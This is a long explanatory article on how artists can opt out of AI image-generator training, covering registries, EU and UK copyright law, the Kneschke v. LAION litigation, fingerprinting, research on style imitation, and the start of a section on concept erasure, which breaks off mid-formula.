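Blocking is stronger than a tag, because a tag works only if the developer respects it. But a request can still keep a site out of an archive whose operator respects such requests, as Common Crawl does. In a random sample of Slovak domains, Lawenda found that 2.75 percent of the reachable sites missing from Common Crawl's lists had a request for its crawler to stay away, compared with 0.35 percent of the sites on them. This matters for image generators because LAION built its table from Common Crawl's archive.

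Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, reports that artists on social media mostly thought the changes at ArtStation were overdue or too late, and points out that AI companies would already have scraped the site for years. The new default can't affect those copies. In November, ArtStation followed up with stricter rules for declaring AI-generated work and filters that hide it by default. Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?* says the response was mixed. These measures help people find human-made art but don't affect training.

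### Who should do the work?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticised the opt-out approach soon after Spawning announced its 80 million opt-outs. In AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, they argued that developers were shifting the burden of their business onto artists. Many artists didn't know their work had been used for training, and those who did had to find and mark the pictures one at a time.

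They put a price on this. If artists wanted to opt out 100 million images, each image took a minute, and an hour of an artist's time was worth $15, the cost would be

100,000,000 ÷ 60 × $15 = $25 million

or about a quarter of all the money that Stability AI had raised at that point. They considered a minute per image a conservative estimate.

Artists spent far less than $25 million worth of time. At the same rate, the 40,000 pictures registered through the search tool took about 670 hours, worth $10,000, and the platforms and large rightsholders registered the rest in bulk. The $25 million figure is more useful for explaining why individual artists registered so few. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argued that the scheme achieved what it did only because organisations acted for artists, so it made no sense to leave the problem to individuals.

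Dryhurst told VentureBeat that "technically anyone could scrape the web" and that he had "no false confidence" about enforcing every request. But he expected most people to use a few models from large organisations, and he saw no reason why those organisations wouldn't honour a list that someone else had compiled for them. A single list would also spare artists from making the same request repeatedly. Spawning later compared the various signals to slices of Swiss cheese, which have holes in different places but cover most of the sandwich if enough are stacked.

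This was a sensible first step. In early 2023 most artists had no alternative, since OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered no opt-out, and Kapoor and Narayanan said they didn't blame the artists who had built the tool. The weak point was Dryhurst's expectation about the large organisations. Spawning soon complained that Google and Meta were setting up their own procedures, and nothing required any of the large organisations to use its registry.

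Opt-out signals have multiplied since then. Publishers now have at least ten ways to object to AI training, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals* from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In March 2026, the IPTC recommended that publishers use thirteen techniques. A newspaper with a technical department may manage that, but UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?* reports that most visual artists lack the know-how or the access to block crawlers.

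The UK government met the same objection when it considered a national "do not train" registry. Respondents to its consultation warned that individual creators couldn't keep up with every copy of their work on every platform. The government then shelved the proposal so it could gather more evidence, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Union is still considering a registry.

Some artists reject opt-outs on principle and want developers to ask first. An opt-in would shift the work of finding and contacting people to the companies. In theory, it would also cover unmarked copies. A developer couldn't treat the newspaper's copy of Vennick's ferry as available just because nobody had objected. But the developer would still have to work out whose picture it was, and LAION's table doesn't record that.

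### Cloaking and leaving

Artists who don't trust developers to respect their wishes can alter their pictures instead. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, leads the team behind two free tools for doing this, Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze changes an image's pixels very slightly, so that a model trained on it learns a different style from the one people see. Nightshade is meant to harm the model. An altered picture of a castle still looks like a castle to a person, but a model may learn it as a truck. By November 2023 people had downloaded Glaze 1.5 million times, according to Bloomberg Law. Zhao didn't regard Nightshade as a solution to artists' problems and hoped mainly that it would discourage scraping. Neither tool offers dependable protection now. Researchers have repeatedly shown that they can detect, weaken or remove such alterations, and an artist can't strengthen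 a picture that someone has already downloaded. The tools may still make careless scraping more troublesome, but they don't protect unaltered copies that were already online.

Other artists stop posting. In November 2026 CNN spoke to more than a dozen artists about AI for a story that BNN Bloomberg carried as *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Some had paused their accounts or were considering leaving Meta's platforms, partly because of changes Meta had proposed to its terms of service, and some were turning to Patreon or Substack, where creators can charge their followers. One of the artists, the British watercolourist Matty Burnham, discovered in 2024 that a Pinterest account was impersonating him. Whoever ran it had made AI versions of his paintings and listed them on fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram. He traced the account to Ho Chi Minh City but never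 found out who was behind it.

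## The European Union's opt-out from data mining

Spawning's registry depended on developers' goodwill, but in the European Union an artist's objection can have legal force, because developers may copy works for data mining only if the rightsholder has not forbidden it. The objection must take the right form, and at the end of 2026 courts, companies and the European Commission were still working out which forms count.

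### The rule

A developer who wants to analyse a picture first has to copy it, and copying normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The developer must have lawful access to the work, which is usually the case for a picture on a public web page. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work and has done so "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material on the public web.

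If Orla Vennick puts a photograph of a harbour on her website, a developer may copy it for mining without her permission unless she has already made a valid rights reservation. She can't opt out of the separate exception in Article 3, which covers research organisations that mine works for scientific research.

The directive is three years older than Stable Diffusion and does not mention training an image generator. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the larger image generators, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how they identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Regulators enforce this duty, but if a developer ignored Vennick's reservation, she would still have to sue under copyright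 law herself.

### Robert Kneschke against LAION

The best-known test of the rule is a dispute between Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, and the nonprofit LAION over a single download. Stability AI used LAION's table of image links. To build the table, LAION downloaded each picture, used software to check that the description matched the picture, and left out the poor matches.

In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded the preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a photo agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), in which CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, translates the court's own summary. Kneschke asked for an injunction. According to the law firm Freshfields, LAION replied that the download was a temporary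 copy, that it was data mining, and that the photographer had implicitly consented.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on the research exception and so, as the law firm Bird & Bird points out, did not have to decide whether the general exception applied. The court still commented on the agency's terms, and leaned towards accepting a reservation in ordinary language as machine-readable. It thought it would be inconsistent to let developers build ever better language software without expecting them to use it to read such reservations.

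The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and took a stricter view of the agency's terms. It agreed that the download was a copy, but held that it was data mining because LAION had made it to find out whether a picture matched its description, whatever anyone later did with the table. German law requires objections for works online to be machine-readable, which the directive gives only as an example. The agency's objection didn't count because Kneschke had not shown that a machine could read an objection in ordinary language at the time of the download.

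This part of the judgment depends heavily on the date of the download. Language software has improved a lot since 2021, and a photographer suing over a download in 2026 might be able to prove what Kneschke couldn't. The judgment also depends on what "readable" means. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that LAION argued software must be able to find a restriction, understand it and classify it correctly without risk of misinterpretation. Taken literally, that would rule out most terms and conditions, since even lawyers disagree about what they mean.

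Kneschke would have lost even with a perfect reservation of rights, because the court also accepted LAION's research defence. LAION is a non-commercial organisation, and the court regarded building the dataset as a methodical, verifiable process aimed at producing knowledge later. The defence applied even though companies could use the dataset, since anyone can use something published openly.

The court allowed a further appeal, and Kneschke confirmed within two weeks that he would bring one, according to Preiss's *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals* (2025). Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining, according to *Datensatz für KI-Training*,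 a report by the news agency AFP carried by Unternehmen-Heute. LAION's argument seems stronger, since software that analyses billions of pictures still has to process each of them.

The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said that the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. A referral could delay a final answer for a long time. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision.

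Neither Hamburg court had to decide whether training a generator is data mining. A Munich court read the data-mining exception narrowly in November 2025, in a case about song lyrics that a language model had memorised. According to the headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database, the exception covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during training. If that is right, an artist doesn't need to opt out of copying during training, because the developer needs permission for it anyway. The case is under appeal.

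A year later, Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, discussed the same question in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, which concerns a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over its chatbot. He considered the questions about training hypothetical and advised the Court not to answer them, but offered provisional views in case it did. He thinks training involves copying works, and that the EU's general limits on copyright exceptions give no reason to narrow the exception for mining. The Court does not have to follow his advice.

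### One photograph on two websites

The AI Act does not specify which signals developers must look for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments from July 2025, is more specific. Under Measure 1.3, signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and to comply with other machine-readable protocols that a European or international standards body has adopted. A protocol without such backing can also qualify if it is up to date and widely used, and if rightsholders and AI companies have generally agreed on it in talks run by the Commission. The full text appears in *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the think tank Open Future's answers to a Commission survey.

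These promises cover data that a company collects with its own crawlers or ones run on its behalf. The measure leaves collections compiled by third parties to ordinary copyright law. This is a significant gap for image generators, because Stability AI worked from LAION's table. It is unclear whether a program that downloads pictures from such a table counts as a crawler.

Suppose a travel blog that has no objection to mining saves a copy of Vennick's harbour photograph and posts it. How well each kind of signal protects her then depends on what the signal is attached to.

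| Signal | Attached to | Photograph on her website | Copy on the blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A website | Covered | Not covered |
| TDMRep | A website, page or file address | Covered | Not covered |
| Metadata | The image file | Covered | Covered if the label survives |
| Fingerprint registry | The picture's appearance | Covered once she registers it | Covered if software recognises it |

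A crawler that visits the blog reads the blog's robots.txt file, which Vennick can't edit. Kneschke had a similar problem, since only the agency could change its website's settings. Even on Vennick's own site, the file can block a crawler but can't let it in on the condition that its owner won't use the picture for training. If a company uses one crawler for both search and training, Vennick may have to choose between appearing in search results and keeping her picture out of the training data.

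The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets her make a legal statement instead. She sets a value that reserves the right to mine, and can add a link to her licensing terms. The statement can apply to her whole website or to a single page, or her server can send it with a file. Open Future notes that TDMRep is one of the few protocols that refer explicitly to Article 4(3), but reports limited use, mostly by news publishers close to its development. The statement is not attached to the blog's copy, which comes from a different server.

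If the blog had no right to post the photograph, she could argue that a developer lacks lawful access to that copy and that the exception therefore doesn't apply. But a crawler can't distinguish an unlicensed copy from a licensed one.

A label inside the image file can travel with the photograph. C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, can include a statement about mining and training. The label remains if the blogger posts the file unchanged, but the blog's software may strip it while resizing the picture. X and Pinterest removed a similar label when Spawning tested it. Open Future considers C2PA mature and useful for files that move through controlled channels, but insufficient on the open web. *Copyright & AI* (2026), from the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry lobby's website, adds that people can alter such labels and that a label is not reliable evidence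 of who owns a picture.

A registry can recognise the photograph from its appearance. One candidate for this is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a kind of digital fingerprint. Roughly, the software shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, measures the broad pattern of light and dark, and records a 1 for each measurement above the median and a 0 for each one below it. The result might be a string of 64 digits. Recompressing the photograph changes few of them, while an unrelated picture usually differs in about half.

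Vennick would compute this fingerprint once and register it with her objection. A developer who had downloaded the blog's copy would compute its fingerprint and ask the registry for close matches. It wouldn't matter where the copy came from or what had happened to its label. As Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* points out, she could also change her objection later by editing one record, whereas she could hardly change the labels on files already in circulation.

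Somebody has to decide how close a match must be. If the digits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, the chance that two such pictures differ in no more than k of 64 digits would be

[C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,k)] ÷ 2⁶⁴

where C(64,i) is the number of ways to choose i digits out of 64. For k = 6, the chance is about 4.5 in a trillion. With 160 million registered works, the number of opt-outs Stability AI reported in 2023, about 0.07 percent of unregistered pictures would match something by accident. Developers could live with that. For k = 10, the chance for each pair rises to about 1 in 100 million, and roughly 80 percent of unregistered pictures would have an accidental match. A registry that tried too hard to catch edited copies with such a short fingerprint would be useless.

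Longer fingerprints largely solve this. With 256 digits and the same proportion of differences allowed, the calculated number of accidental matches falls almost to zero. However, real photographs are less random than coin tosses, because many people photograph the same harbours from the same places. Some copies would also probably still go undetected, because a tight crop changes the pattern of light and dark.

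Labels and fingerprints also raise a legal problem, because the developer must download a picture to check it, and a download is already a copy. The law has a separate exception for some temporary copies, but the Regional Court of Hamburg rejected that defence for LAION's downloads. A developer who deletes each reserved picture straight after the check might have a stronger defence.

### The missing list

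Measure 1.3 refers to protocols on which the parties have generally agreed. To seek that agreement, the Commission opened a survey on 1 December 2025 and extended the deadline from 9 to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Two workshops were to follow. The Commission would then publish a list of accepted protocols and review it at least every two years, according to SCL, a British society for technology law.

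The survey covered seven candidates besides robots.txt, including TDMRep, C2PA and two of Spawning's tools, ai.txt and the Do Not Train registry. Open Future answered that nobody appeared to be maintaining either of Spawning's tools. It liked the design of another candidate, TDM.ai, which uses ISCC fingerprints, but said it was not yet in active use. The candidates that would help most with the blog's copy were therefore among the least ready.

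The replies showed strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, and the first workshop, in June 2026, did not resolve it. The Commission postponed the second. The Disruptive Competition Project complained that the Commission had excluded technology companies' trade associations from the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. The plan was to invite every company that had signed the code, however, which weakens that complaint.

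The lobby's practical objection is stronger. The lobby argues that forcing developers to support several immature protocols would be expensive, and that the Commission should leave the matter to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body responsible for robots.txt. But Wolters Kluwer reported in December 2025 that the IETF's working group on AI preferences had largely stalled. Its draft vocabulary contained only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and neither was close to consensus.

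Opt-out signals need a shared vocabulary because a signal is useless if two programs interpret it differently. Cloudflare had meanwhile introduced its own terms for training, search and the use of a page in an AI system's answers, and a group of mainly American publishers had released another set with broader categories. If Vennick forbids "training" in one format and allows "search" in another on her website, a developer still has to work out whether she has reserved data mining as EU law defines it.

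In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) told the Commission that there was still no agreed standard, and that even robots.txt was not being respected as it should be. The Commission appears not to have published its list by early December. Until it does, robots.txt remains the only protocol that Measure 1.3 names, and it does not protect the copy on the blog.

### A registry for Europe

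The Commission has also studied whether the EU should run a registry based on fingerprints. The study, published in July 2026, concluded that a registry was technically feasible. It proposed a pilot with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations, according to Preiss (2026) in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*. Artists could register through web forms, and large rightsholders could submit their catalogues in bulk. The registry could also list websites that developers should skip, which would avoid some of the unnecessary downloads.

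Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* explains that the registry would not store pictures, sell licences or decide who owns a work. Leaving ownership aside makes the project more manageable, but it could lead to disputes. A stranger could register Vennick's photograph, or a photographer and an agency could give conflicting instructions for the same picture. The study covers procedures for such disputes, which would have to be cheap enough for illustrators to use.

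STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* objects that the system would be expensive to build and maintain, and would not resolve doubts about whether AI companies comply. A registry is less valuable to the academic publishers STM represents than to most artists, because publishers can more easily afford lawyers and technical staff. But the doubts about compliance apply to everyone. A developer could learn from the registry that Vennick objects, but she couldn't find out whether the developer had checked it.

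The Commission has promised only to consider the next steps. The European Parliament had voted in March for new rules to protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). In September the Commission opened a broader consultation, until 3 November, on copyright, including its use in AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The opt-out may therefore change before its first version works properly.

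### Where the opt-out stops

A reservation restricts copying, so it comes too late for a model that has already trained on the photograph. Article 4 does not require the developer to retrain the model or edit its weights. The position is less clear for pictures a developer has collected but not yet used. Measure 1.3 refers to reservations "at the time of crawling", which a company might take as permission to train on an old collection despite a newer objection. Spawning wants developers to check again before training. If training involves making new copies, as Szpunar thinks, artists have a reasonable argument that a later reservation should apply to the next model.

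Many artists posted their work long before they had any reason to opt out. A reader of *LAION Round 2* commented that the overwhelming majority of online content has no machine-readable objection attached and would remain free to mine. The reader proposed letting ordinary terms and conditions count as an objection, which the Hamburg appeal court refused to do for a download made in 2021.

The research exception is another way around an objection, but a limited one. A company that uses LAION's table has to download the pictures itself, and LAION's exemption doesn't cover those copies, so Vennick's reservation should still bind the company. But a research organisation can also train a model and publish the weights, and a company can then build a product on them without copying her photograph. University researchers in Munich, for example, helped to develop the original Stable Diffusion. The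 directive limits abuse of this route by denying the exception to an organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

Copyright is also territorial, and a developer may do all its copying in the United States. The AI Act's preamble calls on providers that offer a model in the EU to respect EU reservations wherever they train it. That gives regulators something to enforce, but it doesn't clearly give Vennick a claim over copies made in California.

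The opt-out in Article 4 deals with copying works and does not mention style, so Vennick's reservation gives her no right to stop a generator from learning a similar look from other painters' work.

### The United Kingdom

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a similar system. Developers could train commercial models on any work to which they had lawful access, unless the rightsholder had objected in a machine-readable format. British law already allowed data mining for non-commercial research, but not for commercial purposes. Artists would therefore have had to opt out to keep a protection they already had, at least in law. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest. Only about 3 percent of respondents to the government's online questionnaire supported its preferred option.

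The government has since shelved the plan and says it won't change copyright law until it is confident that reform would meet its objectives, according to Pinsent Masons. It was concerned about the burden on individual creators and that existing opt-out tools lacked common standards and were not accessible or precise enough. This still appears to be the position at the end of 2026. A developer generally needs Vennick's permission to copy her photograph in the UK to train a commercial generator, even if she has not objected. In principle, this is the opt-in many artists want, but it does not apply when a developer makes the copy abroad.

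## Experiments with models that saw little or none of an artist's work

A rights reservation can keep a developer from copying an artist's pictures, and many artists hope it will also keep the generator from imitating their style. Experiments suggest that it can prevent imitation by users who type the artist's name, provided few copies of her work remain in the training data. It does little to stop users who have some of her pictures.

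### How many pictures a model needs

The most direct test would be to train the same generator many times, varying the number of one artist's pictures, and see how many it takes for imitation to begin. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, the published version of their threshold study, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimate that this would cost about $10 million for a single artist. They instead compared different artists within existing models. If a model imitates artists with 500 training pictures well and artists with 50 badly, the threshold is probably between those numbers.

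The researchers counted the pictures by each of 400 classical and 400 modern artists in the training data. They searched the captions for names, but on average only 60 percent of the images whose captions mentioned an artist or a celebrity actually showed that artist's work or that person. So they collected up to ten reference pictures for each name and used software to discard captioned images that didn't resemble any of them.

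The researchers gave each model five short prompts, such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the artist's name. They then used software trained to recognise artistic styles to compare the results with the artist's most similar training pictures. As in the 2024 version, the threshold is the number of training pictures at which the average similarity score first jumps. They did the same for faces.

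| Model | Training collection | Modern artists | Classical artists | Politicians' faces | Celebrities' faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier diffusion model | LAION-400M | 412 | 416 | 449 | 626 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B | 208 | 304 | 284 | 399 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B | 212 | 302 | 302 | 371 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 292 | 330 | 385 | 617 |

Most of these thresholds are higher than the 2024 estimates, but they still rise between versions 1.5 and 2.1. The models may need more pictures of celebrities than of politicians because celebrities are more often pictured with other people.

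Suppose LAION's table lists 960 pictures with Orla Vennick's name in the caption: 240 on her own website and three copies of each elsewhere. She registers her domain for opt-out, and the developer honours the request, which leaves 720 pictures. That is far above the highest threshold for artists, so typing her name should still produce her style. Another illustrator also has 240 pictures on his website, but only 60 copies elsewhere. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could probably have imitated him if trained on all 300, but probably not if trained on only the 60 that remain after the same request.

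In general, if a model would otherwise train on N pictures and the threshold is T, an opt-out has to remove more than

1 − T/N

of them. With a threshold of 212, that is 78 percent of Vennick's pictures. Van Gogh had about 213,000 in the training data, so with the classical threshold of 302 a developer would have to remove about 99.9 percent.

These figures are only a rough guide. Verma and colleagues stress that the method estimates a threshold for a whole group of artists and can't give one for Van Gogh in particular. When they recalculated the classical threshold for version 1.1 on random subsets of the artists, it typically varied by about 56 pictures either way. They also used only older models. The method requires access to the training data, which most developers of current commercial generators don't publish.

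The researchers' follow-up test also found a more gradual change than the word "threshold" suggests. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures of ten politicians who had become well known only after its release, mixed with 10,000 other images. The average resemblance score was 0.07 with 50 pictures of a politician, 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.36 with 700. They chose 250 as the threshold because 0.26 was the average score of politicians above the original threshold, which was 234 pictures for this model, but 200 pictures already produced about four-fifths of that score. The close match between 250 and 234 also means less than it appears to, because 250 pictures among 10,000 are a far larger share than 234 among 2.3 billion.

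Counting an artist's training pictures by name can also miss most of them. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to have only 19, yet the model imitated him well. Another 15,850 had captions that gave his name only as "Mossa". A developer who removed only the pictures captioned with his full name would have left those 15,850 in the training data.

Pictures whose captions don't name anyone are even harder to count. In a random sample of 100,000 LAION images, Verma and colleagues found Abraham Lincoln's face in 52, and only one of those captions mentioned him. They considered missing these pictures acceptable because they were a tiny share of the sample. But they estimated that the full collection contains 1.17 million of them, compared with the roughly 71,000 pictures they counted for him. Unnamed pictures can still teach a model a face, though not which name goes with it. Unlabelled copies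 of Vennick's prints could teach it her style in the same way.

### A model trained on photographs

An opt-out by one artist also leaves everyone else's art in the training data. *GUDA* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 styles, then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on 59 of them. Leaving out one style, such as Cubism, in this way takes little compute. But Stable Diffusion 1.5's original training data already included plenty of Cubist pictures, so the experiment can't show what a model trained without them would do.

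In *Opt-In Art* (2024), Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues removed nearly all art from a large collection of photographs with machine-written captions, then trained a new model on it from scratch. One filter removed pictures whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "baroque". Another used CLIP to remove photographs that resembled such terms, for instance because a tapestry was visible in the background. About 9.1 million pictures remained. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of them and found art in about 70, none of it a painting, compared with 315 in a sample of the same size before filtering. At that rate, around 65,000 pictures in the whole collection still contained some art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. By their estimate, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had trained on more than 191 million pictures containing art.

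They also avoided CLIP as the text encoder because its own training could have brought in knowledge of artists' styles, as seems to have happened with Rutkowski's. They instead used BERT, a language model trained only on text. That text may have included facts about artists, such as that Van Gogh painted sunflowers.

The resulting model made good photographs. On pictures similar to its training data, it achieved an FID of 12.12, better than Stable Diffusion 1.4's 17.74. FID measures how far generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. On a more varied set of everyday photographs, it scored 23.60, worse than Stable Diffusion's 12.54. It couldn't produce a picture in Van Gogh's style. Ren and colleagues used his paintings to search automatically for an input that would make the unaltered model imitate his style. The search worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on the new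 model. They tried this with only one artist, but it is good evidence that the style wasn't hidden in the weights under another name.

Ren and colleagues then added the styles of 17 artists, one at a time, with a separate LoRA for each. The training sets had between 9 and 50 paintings, about 22 on average. This worked, although Verma and colleagues needed 250 pictures in their fine-tuning test. As with Hollie Mengert's 32 illustrations, repetition probably explains much of the difference. Verma and colleagues' software went through its pictures once, while Ren and colleagues' processed each painting more than 200 times on average.

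Ren and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks and kept the 42 who passed a reliability check. Participants saw three works by an artist and chose which of two other pictures matched the style better. They preferred the photograph-trained model with its add-on to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 76.2 percent of comparisons, but the add-on had trained on the artist's paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. In a fairer comparison, where both had add-ons and restyled existing pictures, the two models did about equally well. When the alternative was a real painting, participants usually chose the real painting, but they picked the photograph-trained model's picture 17.5 percent of the time and Stable Diffusion's 11.1 percent.

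The painter Alan Kenny agreed to let the researchers imitate him and supplied 11 works. He found the compositions weak but said people who knew his art would recognise it in the results. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time."

Ren and colleagues also estimated which training pictures had most influenced some of the results. For an imitation of Picasso, the top five were all his paintings, while for imitations of Matisse and Lichtenstein they were photographs. These estimates are approximate, but they fit the idea that a model learns a lot about colour, shape and light from photographs and then needs only a few examples to learn how one artist uses them.

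This supports one argument for asking artists' permission first. A developer doesn't need millions of unlicensed paintings to offer a few styles whose creators have agreed. But as Ren and colleagues point out, restricting the training data may not protect a style either, since a handful of pictures is enough to add it later.

### Copying from an uploaded picture

Fine-tuning takes time and some skill, but many generators now let users upload a picture and ask for a new one in the same style. The software converts the picture into numbers that guide the new image, much as it does with a prompt, without changing the model's weights.

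With the older models, copying a style from an uploaded picture depended heavily on how much art the base model had already seen. Ren and colleagues tested StyleAligned, a method that makes a new image share features with a reference picture during generation. On a style measure where 1 means identical, it scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.22 with the model trained on photographs. When they compared StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion with their own add-on, participants chose the add-on only 31.5 percent of the time. Removing almost all art from the training data therefore weakened this kind of copying, but an individual opt-out removes one artist and leaves millions of other paintings. Vennick's request would probably do little to stop a model from copying a print that a user uploads, because the model could still learn about ink and wash from other artists' work.

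Current generators are much better at following reference pictures. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tested how well eleven models combined several references. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 88.79 and Google's Nano Banana Pro 85.1, while FLUX.2, the highest-scoring open-weight model, scored 51.3. Even the strongest models sometimes copied the wrong details. The scores measure how well models follow references in general, so they don't show how well a model copies style alone. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, did the grading, which may have affected the scores of Google's own generators.

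*Thinking in Pictures* (2026) comes closer to what worries artists. One of its tasks gives a model several works by one artist and asks for a new work that the artist might plausibly have made. Gemini again grades the results. On tasks about style, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.519 or 0.581, depending on the statistic, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare models over many pictures, but not to settle a dispute about a single picture.

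Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, had 12 methods, including ChatGPT, redraw six pictures in the style of 12 paintings and prints, and collected 34,608 votes on the results from 264 people. The reference works were out of copyright and included Hokusai's *Great Wave*, which any large generator has almost certainly trained on. Tests like this generally can't show whether a model that copies the *Great Wave* well is using the uploaded picture, what it learned from Hokusai's work in training, or both. For an artist who has opted out, the important question is how well a model can copy a style without having trained on the artist's work, and the best evidence on that still comes from Ren and colleagues' study of a much older kind of model.

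### Why measures of style disagree

All of these results depend on how someone decides that two pictures have the same style. An early method, which *DiffSim* (2024) traces to research on style transfer, uses a table called a Gram matrix. A vision network scans a picture for many features, such as thin dark lines or patches of pale green. If Fᵢₖ is the strength of feature i at position k, each entry in the table is

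Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ · Fⱼₖ

The entry is large when features i and j tend to occur in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so it keeps the texture but discards the layout. Two of Vennick's harbours would have similar tables even if the boats were in different places. But the method also misses composition, which Kenny thought the imitations of his work got wrong.

CLIP can compare pictures too, but two harbours may score highly just because they are both harbours. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a more specialised measure, Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), which Verma and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both used. Its network trains on pictures with style labels. It learns to give similar lists of numbers to pictures that share a label, and to two versions of one picture altered in ways that preserve its style. The software then compares two lists,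 u and v, by the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. CSD still has trouble distinguishing artists with similar styles. Verma and colleagues found that it couldn't reliably separate prints by Kitagawa Utamaro and Tsukioka Yoshitoshi.

In *StyleJudge*, Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared several other measures with 728 human ratings of pictures restyled as, for example, Impressionist paintings or mosaics. The Gram matrix had a correlation with the ratings of only 0.041, and CLIP 0.168. LPIPS, which they used to reward results that stayed close to the original picture, had a correlation of −0.404, so people tended to prefer the pictures that had changed more. Their own model, which is given examples of the style before scoring, reached 0.291.

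These low numbers are partly due to how the pictures were rated. The raters were project members without formal art training, and only one of them rated each picture. They also had to give a low score if the restyling had badly damaged the picture's content, so the scores didn't measure style alone. In a small pilot, two raters' scores had a correlation of just 0.25.

Verma and colleagues reported a far better result for CSD, a correlation of 0.91 with an art expert's ratings. But the ratings came from a single expert and covered 20 artists, half of them above the threshold and half below it. Distinguishing artists whom a model imitates well from those it imitates poorly is much easier than ranking individual pictures that all look roughly right.

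People don't fully agree about style either. When Deng and colleagues had a second group repeat some of the comparisons, the agreement on style was equivalent to two people making the same choice about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement fell to about 69 percent when the two pictures imitated different works.

Su and colleagues found that generated pictures looked less like an artist's real work as the prompts became more complex. Verma and colleagues used very short prompts, so their thresholds may be too low for the long, detailed prompts that many people write.

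A raw score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model that has never trained on Vennick's work scores 0.3 when asked for a harbour in ink and wash, then 0.4 is a small gain. For an artist with a more unusual style and a baseline of 0.1, the same 0.4 would be strong evidence of imitation. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026), which studies tools that alter pictures to prevent imitation, deals with this by generating 20 images from the base model, 20 after fine-tuning on the original artwork and 20 after fine-tuning on the protected version. It then puts the scores for every artwork on a common scale. To check an opt-out in the same way, a tester would need a second copy of the generator trained without the artist's pictures, which hardly anyone except the developer could afford to make.

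## Erasing a style from a trained model

A developer that has trained a model on an artist's pictures could train a new one without them, but this would be expensive. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023). At that rate, retraining for one request a week would take about 890 GPUs running day and night. The developer could save up requests for its next version, as Stability AI promised to do, but people would keep using the current one in the meantime.

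Retraining a model on filtered data doesn't always remove the unwanted content. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues gave that version 4,703 prompts from a collection meant to provoke inappropriate pictures and still found 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. They proposed editing the finished model instead, an early form of concept erasure.

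### Training a model to avoid a name

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), makes a picture less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the artist's name:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) ÷ P(name | x)^η

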